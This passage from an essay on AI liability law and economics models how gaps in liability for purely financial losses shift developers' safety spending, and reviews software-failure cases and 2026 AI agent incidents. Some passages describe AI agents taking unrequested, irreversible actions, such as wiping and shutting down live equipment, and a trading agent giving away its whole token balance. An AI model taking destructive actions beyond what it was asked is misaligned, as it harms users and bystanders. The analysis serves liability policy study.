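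A negligence rule leads to the same choice. If courts require moderate care, a firm that spends 3 to provide it owes nothing when an accident happens, while a firm that spends nothing faces an average bill of 15. Under either rule, the firm has to know the odds and courts have to measure the harm correctly, which is a lot to assume about new AI systems. Herbosch (2025) argues more cautiously in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a company may forgo further safety work if it expects claims to cost less than the precautions, although companies often weigh ethics and reputation too.

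### Neglect and diversion

Shavell's example has only one kind of harm. With two kinds, a gap in liability suggests two predictions that are easy to confuse. One is neglect, where a developer spends too little on preventing financial failures because it does not pay for the harm they cause. The other is diversion, where it moves effort from preventing financial failures to preventing physical ones. A developer can neglect financial failures without doing anything extra to prevent injuries.

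Making developers pay for lost money would lead them to do more financial safety work. It would also take some effort away from preventing injuries if there is diversion, but would leave physical safety work unchanged if there is only neglect.

A worked example shows when each occurs. Suppose a developer's AI system can fail physically or financially, and each kind of failure causes an expected loss of 100 a year if the developer spends nothing to prevent it. Spending x on preventing one kind reduces its expected loss to 100/(1 + x). The first unit of spending halves the loss to 50, the ninth reduces it from 11.1 to 10, and the tenth saves less than it costs. The developer bears all of the physical loss and a share s of the financial loss. This internalised share reaches the developer through courts, contracts, regulators or lost customers.

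**Separate budgets.** Suppose first that the developer can fund any precaution that pays for itself. It spends x on physical safety and y on financial safety, and minimises

x + 100/(1 + x) + y + 100s/(1 + y)

The solution is x = 9 and y = 10√s − 1, or zero where that is negative. The developer spends 9 on physical safety whatever share s of the financial loss it bears. On financial safety it spends 9 if it bears the whole loss, 4 if it bears a quarter and nothing if it bears none. As s falls, the developer neglects financial safety but doesn't divert the money to physical safety. Most of the increase in financial loss occurs when s is close to zero. Reducing s from 1 to 0.25 doubles the remaining loss from 10 to 20, but reducing it from 0.25 to 0 raises that loss to 100.

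A developer with a fixed total of 10 units for both kinds of safety divides them, if it can, so that the last unit saves it the same amount in either use. With s = 1 it spends 5 on each. With s = 0.25 it spends 7 on physical safety and 3 on financial safety, and with s = 0 it spends all 10 on physical safety. This is diversion, and it makes people physically safer. As s falls from 1 to 0, the expected physical loss falls from 16.7 to 9.1, while the expected financial loss rises from 16.7 to 100.

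**One shared precaution.** Finally, suppose a single kind of safety work reduces both losses equally. The developer minimises

x + (1 + s) × 100/(1 + x)

The developer spends 9 if it bears none of the financial loss (s = 0) and about 13.1 if it bears all of it. Even when it bears none, its work to prevent injuries also reduces the financial loss from 100 to 10. Full liability would reduce it further, but only to 7.1.

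| Version | s | Physical spending | Financial spending | Physical loss left | Financial loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| | 0.25 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed total of 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| | 0.25 | 7 | 3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Shared precaution | 1 | 13.1 in all | | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| | 0.25 | 10.2 in all | | 8.9 | 8.9 |
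| | 0 | 9 in all | | 10 | 10 |

The figures are invented, and a different curve would change them. But all three versions have the same gap in liability, and only one produces diversion.

### Which kinds of safety work compete

Collision testing and payment safeguards, such as requiring a bookkeeping agent to ask before paying a new account, fit the version with separate budgets because neither prevents the failures the other targets. Driving a delivery robot at a dummy pedestrian does nothing to stop the agent from paying an invoice twice. A company that can raise money for worthwhile projects can pay for both. If it skips the payment safeguard because strangers cannot sue over lost money, it neglects financial harm without making the robot any safer.

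General alignment training is closer to the shared precaution. It teaches a model to follow the intentions of the people it works for and to avoid harmful actions across many tasks. The agent in the office block mistook working equipment for scrap, then wiped it and shut it down. Training the agent to check before giving an irreversible command could have kept the staircase lit, the database intact and the trading firm connected. Even a developer concerned only about the injury to the visitor's hip would have had a reason to pay for that training.

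The benefit probably won't carry over completely. An agent that has learned to be careful with live electrical equipment may still be careless with bank transfers. Suppose each unit of physical safety work reduces financial losses only as much as a quarter of a unit of financial safety work would. A developer that spends 9 on physical safety then leaves a financial loss of 100/(1 + 2.25), or about 31. That is much less than the 100 lost with no precaution, but about three times the 10 lost if the precaution were fully shared. How far the training carries over may therefore matter as much as the legal rule, and it can't be derived from economic theory.

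The assumption of a fixed total fits the short run best. A developer may have a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and only a handful of people who know how to test it. If they spend an hour looking for dangerous instructions to machinery, they cannot spend it looking for mistaken payments. Over several years the developer can hire and train more testers, so neglect should gradually replace diversion.

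Even in the short run, though, safety work also competes with product development. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might cause. More investigation lowers the chance that the product succeeds. The researchers mention an OpenAI team responsible for long-term risks that was to have 20 per cent of the company's computing resources but never received them. Their model has only one kind of harm, so it cannot show whether effort would move from one kind of safety work to another. But if new products are the main rival for computing power and staff, a developer that does less work on payment safeguards will probably put the freed resources into its next product, and injury prevention will gain little.

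The theory behind diversion comes from the economics of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers whose employer can reward only some of their tasks. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity, because the tasks compete for their time and attention. If more work on one task does not make another harder, rewarding the first does not draw effort away from the second, as when the tasks have separate budgets.

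In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer often cannot reward a task because its results are hard to measure. The employer may then do best to weaken the reward for the measurable task, or to give the two tasks to different people. Weakening liability for injuries would make little sense as a way to prevent financial losses, but a developer could separate the tasks by giving its payments team its own budget and testers. Measurement is also less of an obstacle here than in a school. A court can usually value a mistaken payment more easily than the pain of a broken hip, so the missing reward for preventing financial harm comes from a legal rule that legislators could change.

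Liability can also lead developers to put effort into the wrong part of a single task. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, considers developers who design both a medical system's recommendations and the record on which their liability later depends. They could work on making the record look good in court instead of improving the recommendations. Extending liability to lost money could create the same temptation for developers of financial agents, who control their agents' logs.

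### Why developers bear some financial losses without tort law

For paying customers, s is above zero even if they can never sue in tort. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (Beard, Ford and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes "intrinsic" software, which is built into a product such as a car's antilock brakes, from "extrinsic" software, which users choose and install themselves. Buyers of extrinsic software can count expected accident losses as part of its full price, and a contract can allocate those losses in advance. The buyer of a car may not know that the brakes contain software.

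Suppose a bookkeeping agent's mistakes cost a typical customer $400 a year. A customer who knows this will pay $400 less for the agent than for one that makes no mistakes, so the developer bears the whole loss through the lower price. If customers notice only a quarter of the cost, s is 0.25, and in the version with separate budgets the developer spends 4 on financial safety instead of 9.

Prices can pass this incentive along a chain of companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, suffer the fines and reputational damage, but a safer model is worth more to them, so the provider can charge them more for it.

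This works only if someone in the chain pays for the loss. The trading firm in the office block could complain to its landlord, and the facilities company might lose its contract and blame the developer. But if an agent empties someone's account by mistake, that person may have no dealings with the developer, the deployer or any of their customers. Unless a regulator or a newspaper takes an interest, the loss will not affect the agent's price. The theory therefore predicts that developers will neglect mainly financial losses to strangers, and much less those to informed customers.

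Developers also don't bear every physical loss in full. Herbosch points out that AI agents are complex and unpredictable, which makes it hard for victims to prove carelessness and causation. If a developer bore only a quarter of both the physical and the financial losses, it would spend 4 on preventing each with separate budgets, and would still split a fixed total of 10 equally. If injury claims were enforced this weakly, developers would neglect both kinds of failure without favoring either.

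The gap may also mean that only some of the companies that could have prevented a failure are liable for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's theory to the many parties behind an AI agent and concludes that any party without exposure to a loss is likely to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Even a supervisor who checks each payment carefully may be unable to repair the memory system.

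Under negligence, the difference between paying a small share of losses and owing no duty of care can be especially large. Suppose courts required the developer in the example to spend 9 on financial safety, but careless developers ended up paying only a quarter of the resulting losses. A developer that complied would spend 9 and owe nothing, while one that did not would do best by spending 4 and paying 5, a quarter of the remaining loss of 20, for the same total of 9. At any share above a quarter, complying is cheaper. Negligence can therefore lead developers to meet the standard even when victims of careless developers recover much less than they lost. But without a duty of care there is no standard to meet, and a developer under no other pressure spends nothing on financial safety.

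A developer that bears the full financial loss can also spend too much on prevention if part of that loss is someone else's gain, as with Posner's blocked shop. If gains to others offset three-quarters of the loss in the worked example, the best amount for society would be 4, but a developer with s = 1 would still spend 9. In that case, a developer that bore a quarter of the loss would spend the best amount.

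### Losses larger than the company

Liability also gives developers less reason to prevent harm when they cannot pay for all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

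Suppose a payments agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of receiving a faulty update that costs other people $10 billion, and its developer has $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the expected liability is at most $500,000. Even if the law required compensation for every dollar lost, s would be only 0.05, and the developer in the worked example would spend about 1.2 on prevention instead of 9. An agent that caused one $10 million accident every year would have the same expected loss, but its developer could pay for each accident and would have the full incentive to prevent it.

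Limited assets therefore shift safety effort toward preventing frequent, moderate harms and away from preventing rare, enormous ones, whether physical or financial. This limit matters considerably for software because one faulty update can reach every copy of an agent at once. A start-up selling a trading agent could cause losses that exhaust its assets in an afternoon, while a very large company would do so only in a catastrophe.

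Insurance only partly solves the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought insurance for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves, so they might reasonably refuse to buy it. Shavell finds that insurance restores good incentives if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, insurance may make customers less careful. An insurer could probably check whether an agent has a spending limit, but judging how well the developer trained the agent would be much harder.

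The problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, which can make care worthwhile even if its assets are limited. Shavell (2005) examines another response, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start a risky activity.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes using punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If a company's AI system causes a harm the company can pay for, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the company would also pay for the larger risk. The proposal depends on someone having a claim for the smaller harm. If an agent's early mistakes cause only financial losses, and only to strangers, the economic loss rule could block the lawsuit that would have led to punitive damages for the near miss.

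### What models of AI liability assume about harm

Most of the academic debate has focused on injuries. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), observes that work on self-driving cars and medical AI mostly limits the discussion to physical harm, although these applications are a small fraction of AI's uses. Recent formal models tend to divide harm by its size or by who could have prevented it, rather than by whether it is physical or financial.

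Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, come closest to a model with two kinds of harm. Their example is a self-driving car, which can cause ordinary accidents but might also carry a risk of harm so extreme that full liability is impractical. They find that making AI developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from giving their products too much autonomy, even if the higher liability reduces research and development.

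Chen and Hua also distinguish research that reduces an AI system's risks in general from research aimed only at the extreme risk. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of general research, but it cannot achieve full efficiency when the research targets the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better. The result resembles the worked example, with extreme harm in place of financial harm. Liability for one kind of harm can support precautions that reduce both, but it gives a developer little reason to take precautions that reduce only the other. They attribute the gap to the scale of the harm, though, so the result does not directly apply to a $3,000 payment to the wrong account.

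Other models are about which party should pay. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) look for the best way to share liability between a manufacturer, which decides how many situations its AI can handle alone, and the human who operates it. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li study how liability affects a monopoly's investment in robots that may accidentally harm third parties.

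De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, consider harm from false outputs, which could easily be financial. They find that holding deployers, the businesses that operate AI systems, liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. These models help to decide whether the developer or the deployer should pay for a loss, but the economic loss rule often means that neither has to pay when the loss is purely financial.

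Tsoy's model says more about how developers would divide their effort. It assumes that each unit of safety data reduces accidents by less than the one before, and it gives the total safety level that a business using the model will choose as

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the size of the accident costs that safety work can reduce, A is how sensitive the business's profits are to its costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as the amount of data grows. If β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1, then K is 10. The model's safety before any extra training counts as one of those units, so the business adds 9, as in the worked example.

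Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains with each business over fees and captures only part of the value its safety work creates. Making the provider liable for new kinds of loss gives it more to gain from preventing accidents, but also makes the technology less profitable for everyone, which reduces the return on safety. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the new losses.

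If a regulator only moves existing liability from deployers to the developer, neither safety nor profits change, because the developer raises its fees to match. On this view, whether either of them pays for a stranger's financial loss matters more than which one does.

In an extension of Tsoy's model with several safety properties, each has its own accident costs, and the investment in one does not depend on the investment in another. If one property were avoiding injuries and another were avoiding mistaken payments, removing the penalty for mistaken payments would reduce the work on payments and leave the work on injuries unchanged. This is because the model assumes that the costs of different accidents add up and that companies can buy as much safety data as they want at a constant price. The second assumption fails for a developer with a fixed number of testers, so a gap in liability could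 still shift that developer's work from payments to injuries. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

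## How have courts treated software failures that cost only money?

In the worked example, a developer that bears a quarter of the financial losses it causes still does some financial safety work, while one that bears none of them does none. American courts have decided disputes over faulty software for about forty years, and their decisions give a rough idea of which case is closer to reality. Injured people could usually get their claims heard, but people who lost only money mostly recovered little or nothing, often for reasons other than the economic loss rule.

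### Software that injured people

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat patients with X-rays or electrons. It produced X-rays by firing a strong electron beam at a metal target, and it used a much weaker beam for electron treatment. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could fire the strong beam without the target in place. Earlier models had hardware that prevented this, but the company had removed it and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died. One man in Texas received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180. Victims and their families sued, but the suits were settled, so they produced no ruling on what a developer owes the people its code injures.

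*Bookout v. Toyota* reached a jury. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped up and would not stop. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family claimed that the electronic throttle system was defective, while Toyota blamed the driver. Experts who had studied Toyota's source code testified that one corrupted bit could shut down part of the program, leave the throttle open and disable some of the safeguards. They could not prove this had happened in Bookout's car, because such a fault leaves no trace. In October 2013, the jury nevertheless awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

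*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) lists other claims over physical harm that American courts have been willing to consider. They involved a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart, a computer chip that made a truck stall in an open intersection, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The family in the baby monitor case lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, but South Carolina's highest court accepted that a claim with better evidence could have gone ahead.

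All of these failures involved a machine, but *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the fourteen-year-old who died by suicide, involved only an app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed a negligence claim to proceed. Her ruling let the case continue but did not find the company liable, and no appeal court reviewed it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies had by then barred minors from open-ended chats.

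### A bid that was $1.95 million too low

In December 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program displayed error messages several times, but Mortenson used its figure anyway. After winning the work, Mortenson discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. The bug appeared only under a particular combination of conditions, but other customers had already run into it, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version.

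Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, which is a contract claim. The licence, printed on the disk pouches and in the manuals, limited recovery to the fee Mortenson had paid for the software. Mortenson replied that it had bought the program through a purchase order and had never agreed to the licence. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the software, and that the cap was not too unfair to enforce. One justice dissented, arguing that the purchase order was already a complete contract.

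The economic loss rule did not decide this case, and a negligence claim would probably have failed too. Musser explains that an enforceable waiver also removes the tort duties a software company would otherwise owe. Standard software licences often contain such waivers, and courts routinely enforce them even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. Customers could still sue over an explicit promise about quality, but few vendors make one. Musser cites a 2008 survey that found no reported decision clearly holding that a software vendor had broken an express warranty.

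The usual argument for leaving lost money to contract is that buyers can weigh the risk themselves. Mortenson could hardly have weighed the risk of a bug that only Timberline and a few other customers knew about, though it was a large company and could have checked the total by hand before submitting its bid for a hospital project.

### Data breaches

Lawsuits over stolen data test the economic loss rule more directly, because victims often have no contract covering the loss. Two cases under Pennsylvania law had opposite outcomes.

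In *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club*, thieves stole customers' bank card data that BJ's, a chain of discount stores, had kept against the card networks' rules. Sovereign had issued some of the cards and had to replace them and refund fraudulent purchases. It had no contract with BJ's, so it sued for negligence. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected that claim under the economic loss rule, but allowed Sovereign to pursue a contract claim against the bank that processed BJ's card payments.

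In *Dittman v. UPMC*, a Pittsburgh hospital group required employees to provide their bank details, tax information and Social Security numbers. Hackers stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees and used some of the records to file false tax returns. The employees sued for negligence and lost in two courts before the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for them in 2018. It held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on computers connected to the internet must take reasonable care to protect it. The economic loss rule did not bar the claim because this duty came from the general law, not a contract.

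The federal judges in *Sovereign Bank* had to predict how Pennsylvania's courts would rule, and *Dittman* suggests that they read the economic loss rule too broadly. A bank in Sovereign's position would have a better argument today, but it would still have to show that BJ's owed it a duty. That would be difficult because Sovereign had only issued cards that people used at BJ's, whereas UPMC's employees had given their data to the defendant. The trading firm in the office block would also have difficulty showing a duty in Pennsylvania.

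Other states are divided. Musser describes a 2014 federal ruling on the theft of customer data from the retailer Target. The court examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the claims outright in six. Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that a Georgia appeals court revived a suit against a medical practice over a breach affecting more than 79,000 patients and employees. The court held that a foreseeable risk of a breach was enough to allege a duty of care.

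In *Dittman*, the Target ruling and the Georgia decision, the courts did not decide that the defendant had to pay, but the cases show that American courts sometimes let victims sue over carelessness that caused no physical harm. The defendants were an employer, a retailer and a medical practice, which used software and held other people's data, so they were more like deployers than developers. A ruling that a hospital must protect its employees' records does not establish that the developer of a faulty database program owes those employees anything.

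### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon software that crashed Windows computers around the world. Musser estimates that the crashes caused about $10 billion in losses. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and says it lost more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to all customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. Delta also says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue much of the case (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The surviving claims include gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care, and computer trespass, for entering Delta's systems without permission,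 according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The judge rejected the fraud claim to the extent that it relied on statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim and a claim under a Georgia consumer statute.

The economic loss rule remains a problem for Delta. CRN reports that Delta's general arguments against applying the rule did not persuade the judge. According to CrowdStrike's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a confidential relationship between the companies. Such a relationship could create a duty separate from the contract, much as the duty in *Dittman* was separate from the employees' terms of employment.

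The contract may matter more, because it limits each company's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects it to cap any award in the single-digit millions. Even $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of what Delta says it lost. But Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could recover many times more if it proves that CrowdStrike was extremely careless. CrowdStrike also disputes how much of the loss it caused, saying that Delta took longer to recover because it had outdated systems and refused help.

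The case is still some way from a verdict. In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Passengers of Delta and other airlines were strangers to CrowdStrike, and several of them brought a class action against it for negligence and public nuisance. The suit could have tested whether a developer owes a duty to strangers who lose only money, but a federal court in Texas dismissed it in June 2025 on a different ground. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even if the defendant is not an airline. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the decision in May without giving reasons.

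Judging by its accounts, the outage has cost CrowdStrike about $196 million, roughly 2 per cent of Musser's estimate of worldwide losses. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's annual accounts, records expenses after insurance of $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year. The next quarter added $18 million.

That percentage only approximates the internalised share, because the $196 million includes legal fees and other expenses that compensated nobody and leaves out any sales CrowdStrike lost and the packages it offered customers to keep their business. The company made settlement offers to some customers, but it calls the amount immaterial and says its insurers will cover all of it. Shareholders recovered nothing through their class action, which a court dismissed in January 2026.

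The victims' insurers bore some of the losses. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), a report in Insurance Business, describes a lawsuit in which United says seven insurers paid for its outage losses but an eighth refused to pay its $5 million share. These were cyber policies, which can cover business interruptions that involve no physical damage.

### A duty to customers

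Musser's article in the *New York University Law Review* argues that American tort law gives software developers near immunity. Much software does not control any machine, so its failures can shut down computers, expose data or delete files but are unlikely to injure anyone. A rule against recovering purely financial loss therefore removes most of the claims its developer might face. Licence terms then block many of the rest. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission sometimes penalise companies for poor security, but this does not compensate the victims.

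Most proposals for reform would make developers liable only for security vulnerabilities, flaws that a hacker can exploit. Musser thinks this is a mistake, and compares the CrowdStrike outage with NotPetya, a Russian-sponsored cyberattack in 2017 that did similar damage. The attackers hid their code in accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, which probably could not have stopped them. CrowdStrike apparently rushed out an update without proper testing. Yet a law limited to vulnerabilities could make a company like Linkos liable but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker caused the outage.

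Such a law could also distort safety work. Intel once fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with an update that slowed them by up to half. A developer liable for hacks but not for its own bugs would have a reason to rush out updates like this, even when they hurt customers more than hackers were likely to. Musser is predicting how incentives would work and does not measure how developers behave. The economic loss rule could divert safety work in a similar way, although it distinguishes between kinds of loss rather than causes of failure.

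Musser would instead limit liability according to who suffered the loss. Developers would owe a duty of care to their customers and to a few others with almost as close a relationship to them, but not to the general public. The model is professional malpractice, the exception that lets clients sue their lawyers for lost money. Like Geistfeld, Musser justifies the exception on the ground that clients cannot judge the work, and adds that a professional can promise only to be careful, not to achieve a particular result. Musser argues that the same is true of software, because customers usually cannot see the source code and no developer can promise a program without bugs.

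A court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable developer. Experts would normally testify about the profession's usual practices, though a jury could occasionally find those practices too lax. Under this test, Mortenson would have argued that a reasonable developer would have warned every customer about the known bug. It would also have had a better chance of defeating the licence's cap on liability, since courts are suspicious of professionals who disclaim liability for malpractice.

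Someone without a contract with the developer could sue only if the developer had a financial interest in the work, they belonged to a limited group that the work was meant to benefit, and they lost money by relying on it in a transaction that the developer intended to influence. Musser mentions a possible example, in which law graduates sued the developer of faulty software that a state agency used to report bar exam results. Developers who give their code away would owe no duty to the people who use it.

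In the office block, this reform would give the facilities company a claim against the developer, but the design studio and the trading firm would still have none. Musser recognises that the proposal leaves some victims without a remedy, but argues that customers' claims can provide much of the deterrence. After a data breach, for example, the company that bought the software usually loses far more than any one of the people whose data it held. Musser cites an average cost to the company of $4.88 million.

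That argument is weaker where the customer loses little. If the studio loses its database and the trading firm loses its $50,000 because of the agent's command, the facilities company, which is the customer, may only get a complaint from the landlord. The economic loss rule also protects the facilities company from claims by those two victims, so it has no large damages to recover from the developer. In the worked example, Musser's duty would raise s for losses to customers but leave it close to zero for many losses to strangers.

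The comparison with lawyers has difficulties. The Texas Lawbook reports that since 1989 American courts have almost always refused to hold software engineers to professional standards. One reason is that engineers don't need a licence. Malpractice claimants also usually sue individuals, whereas most programmers work for large companies, and Musser doubts that insurance or new forms of partnership would solve this. Limiting claims to customers might not keep liability affordable either, since an update like CrowdStrike's can reach thousands of them at once.

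Musser defines software to include AI models but sets aside problems specific to them. One such problem could be deciding what a reasonable developer does. Experts can describe the normal way to test an accounting program, but AI agents are new enough that there may be little settled practice to compare a developer's work with.

### How much did the economic loss rule matter?

Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) names software as the most important of several technologies that developed with limited exposure to tort claims. Court decisions only partly support the economic loss rule as the explanation.

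| Case | Financial loss | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000) | Bid $1.95 million too low | Recovery limited to the licence fee | Licence cap |
| *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's* (2008) | Replacement cards and refunds for fraud | Negligence claim rejected | Economic loss rule |
| *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) | False tax returns | Negligence claim allowed | Duty independent of any contract |
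| *Smith v. Intel* (2024) | Slower computers | Negligence claim rejected | Economic loss rule |
| Passengers' suit against CrowdStrike (2025) | Delayed and cancelled flights | Rejected | Federal airline law |
| *Delta v. CrowdStrike* | More than $500 million | Partly allowed, still undecided | Contract cap and proof of gross negligence may decide it |

*Smith v. Intel* arose from an update that slowed Intel's processors. The court dismissed the negligence claims because it did not regard harm to the computers as separate from harm to the processors inside them. The ruling follows the principle in *East River* that contract law governs a product's damage to itself.

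Without the economic loss rule, Sovereign and the Intel customers would have had a better chance of recovering, while Mortenson and the airline passengers would probably have lost anyway. This comparison may understate the rule's effect, because lawyers who know about the rule often don't bring negligence claims.

The rule also makes licence caps more effective, because it bars most tort claims that would let customers avoid a cap by suing for the same loss. That is why Delta needs a duty from outside its contract. If courts kept enforcing the caps, repealing the rule would help customers little, but it could do much more for strangers, who have not agreed to any cap.

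Product liability claims face a separate obstacle, because software may not count as a product. The American Law Institute's restatement on product liability defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. Lubin's working paper, summarised in the blog post *Software* (2024), surveyed all fifty states and found that courts were widely inconsistent about whether software qualifies. The published version, *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025), contrasts this with the European directive, which counts software as a product. American courts have been readier to treat software as "goods" under sales law, and Musser cites a series of cases in which they did so and then enforced the seller's limits on liability. Software companies have therefore often been able to limit their liability under sales law while avoiding product liability.

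In most of the older cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the kind of product from the effect of the kind of loss, because software that injured people was usually part of a machine and software that caused financial loss usually was not. *Garcia* and *Smith v. Intel* reverse this pattern. The court in *Garcia* allowed product liability claims over a death to proceed, although the chatbot was an app and not part of a machine. The negligence claims in *Smith v. Intel* concerned financial loss and failed, even though Intel's processors were tangible products. These are only two trial court decisions, but they suggest that the kind of loss matters independently of the kind of product.

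Even this has exceptions. While Bookout was preparing for trial, other Toyota owners sued because fears of sudden acceleration had reduced the value of their cars. They had not been injured and relied largely on consumer protection and warranty law. In 2013 a federal court approved a settlement worth more than $1 billion, hundreds of times the award in *Bookout*. It included cash payments and a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. Millions of customers with small financial claims can evidently put more pressure on a company than one fatal crash. However, these plaintiffs were Toyota's customers, and the defect they feared was physically dangerous.

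Problems of proof affect both kinds of claim. The family in the baby monitor case lost because of them, and the plaintiffs in Bookout needed experts who had read Toyota's source code. If such an investigation cost $500,000, a family with a $3 million claim might find a lawyer willing to pay for it in return for a share of the award, but a shop that lost $30,000 would not. Many financial losses from software are far smaller than $30,000. UPMC eventually settled for a reported $2.65 million, about $43 for each of the 62,000 employees before legal fees.

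Class actions can make such small claims worth bringing, as they did for UPMC's employees and Toyota owners. Many software companies prevent class actions by their customers by requiring individual arbitration. People who never agreed to those terms are not bound by them, but they may find it harder to sue as a group if their losses are very different. A court could handle claims over 62,000 stolen personnel records together more easily than claims over the varied losses from a single software update, such as an erased database or a missed trade.

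### What court decisions leave out

Published decisions are a poor sample of software failures. The Therac-25 suits, *Garcia* and *Dittman* all ended in settlements, and Toyota settled with Bookout before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Settlement terms are often secret, so court records may understate what companies pay for both injuries and lost money. The public would know almost nothing about CrowdStrike's offers to its customers if the company did not have to report to investors.

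Many victims never sue, so a count of court decisions would miss how their losses were handled. A company that expects to lose under the economic loss rule may absorb the loss or claim on its insurance, in which case the rule has protected the developer from liability. Another may accept a discount from the developer because it wants to keep using the software, in which case the developer pays for part of the harm without any legal duty to do so.

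The decisions also don't show how developers divided their safety budgets. *Mortenson* gives rare evidence of one such choice, because the evidence showed that Timberline had sent a newer version to some of the customers who ran into the bug. Timberline may have held back from sending it to everyone because the licence limited what a mistake could cost, or because its programmers thought the bug too obscure to matter, and the court did not need to decide which.

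## Who pays today when an AI agent loses money or data?

The software in those court cases mostly did one fixed job badly. An AI agent can also take actions that nobody asked for, and in 2026 several did, harming their users or companies that had no connection to them. Those users and companies have borne most of the losses. Developers have paid little that outsiders can trace, although OpenAI now faces at least two lawsuits over one break-in.

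### A consumer whose agent pays too much

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts what followed. Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave its wallet 5 per cent of the supply, and the agent began handing out small amounts to people who asked. One user asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of the new tokens but sent all 53 million it held.

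Pash traced the mistake to a crash. A tool's name exceeded a character limit, the session failed, and the restarted agent had no record that it already owned the tokens. It bought a few more, found 52 million in the wallet and treated the whole balance as the new purchase.

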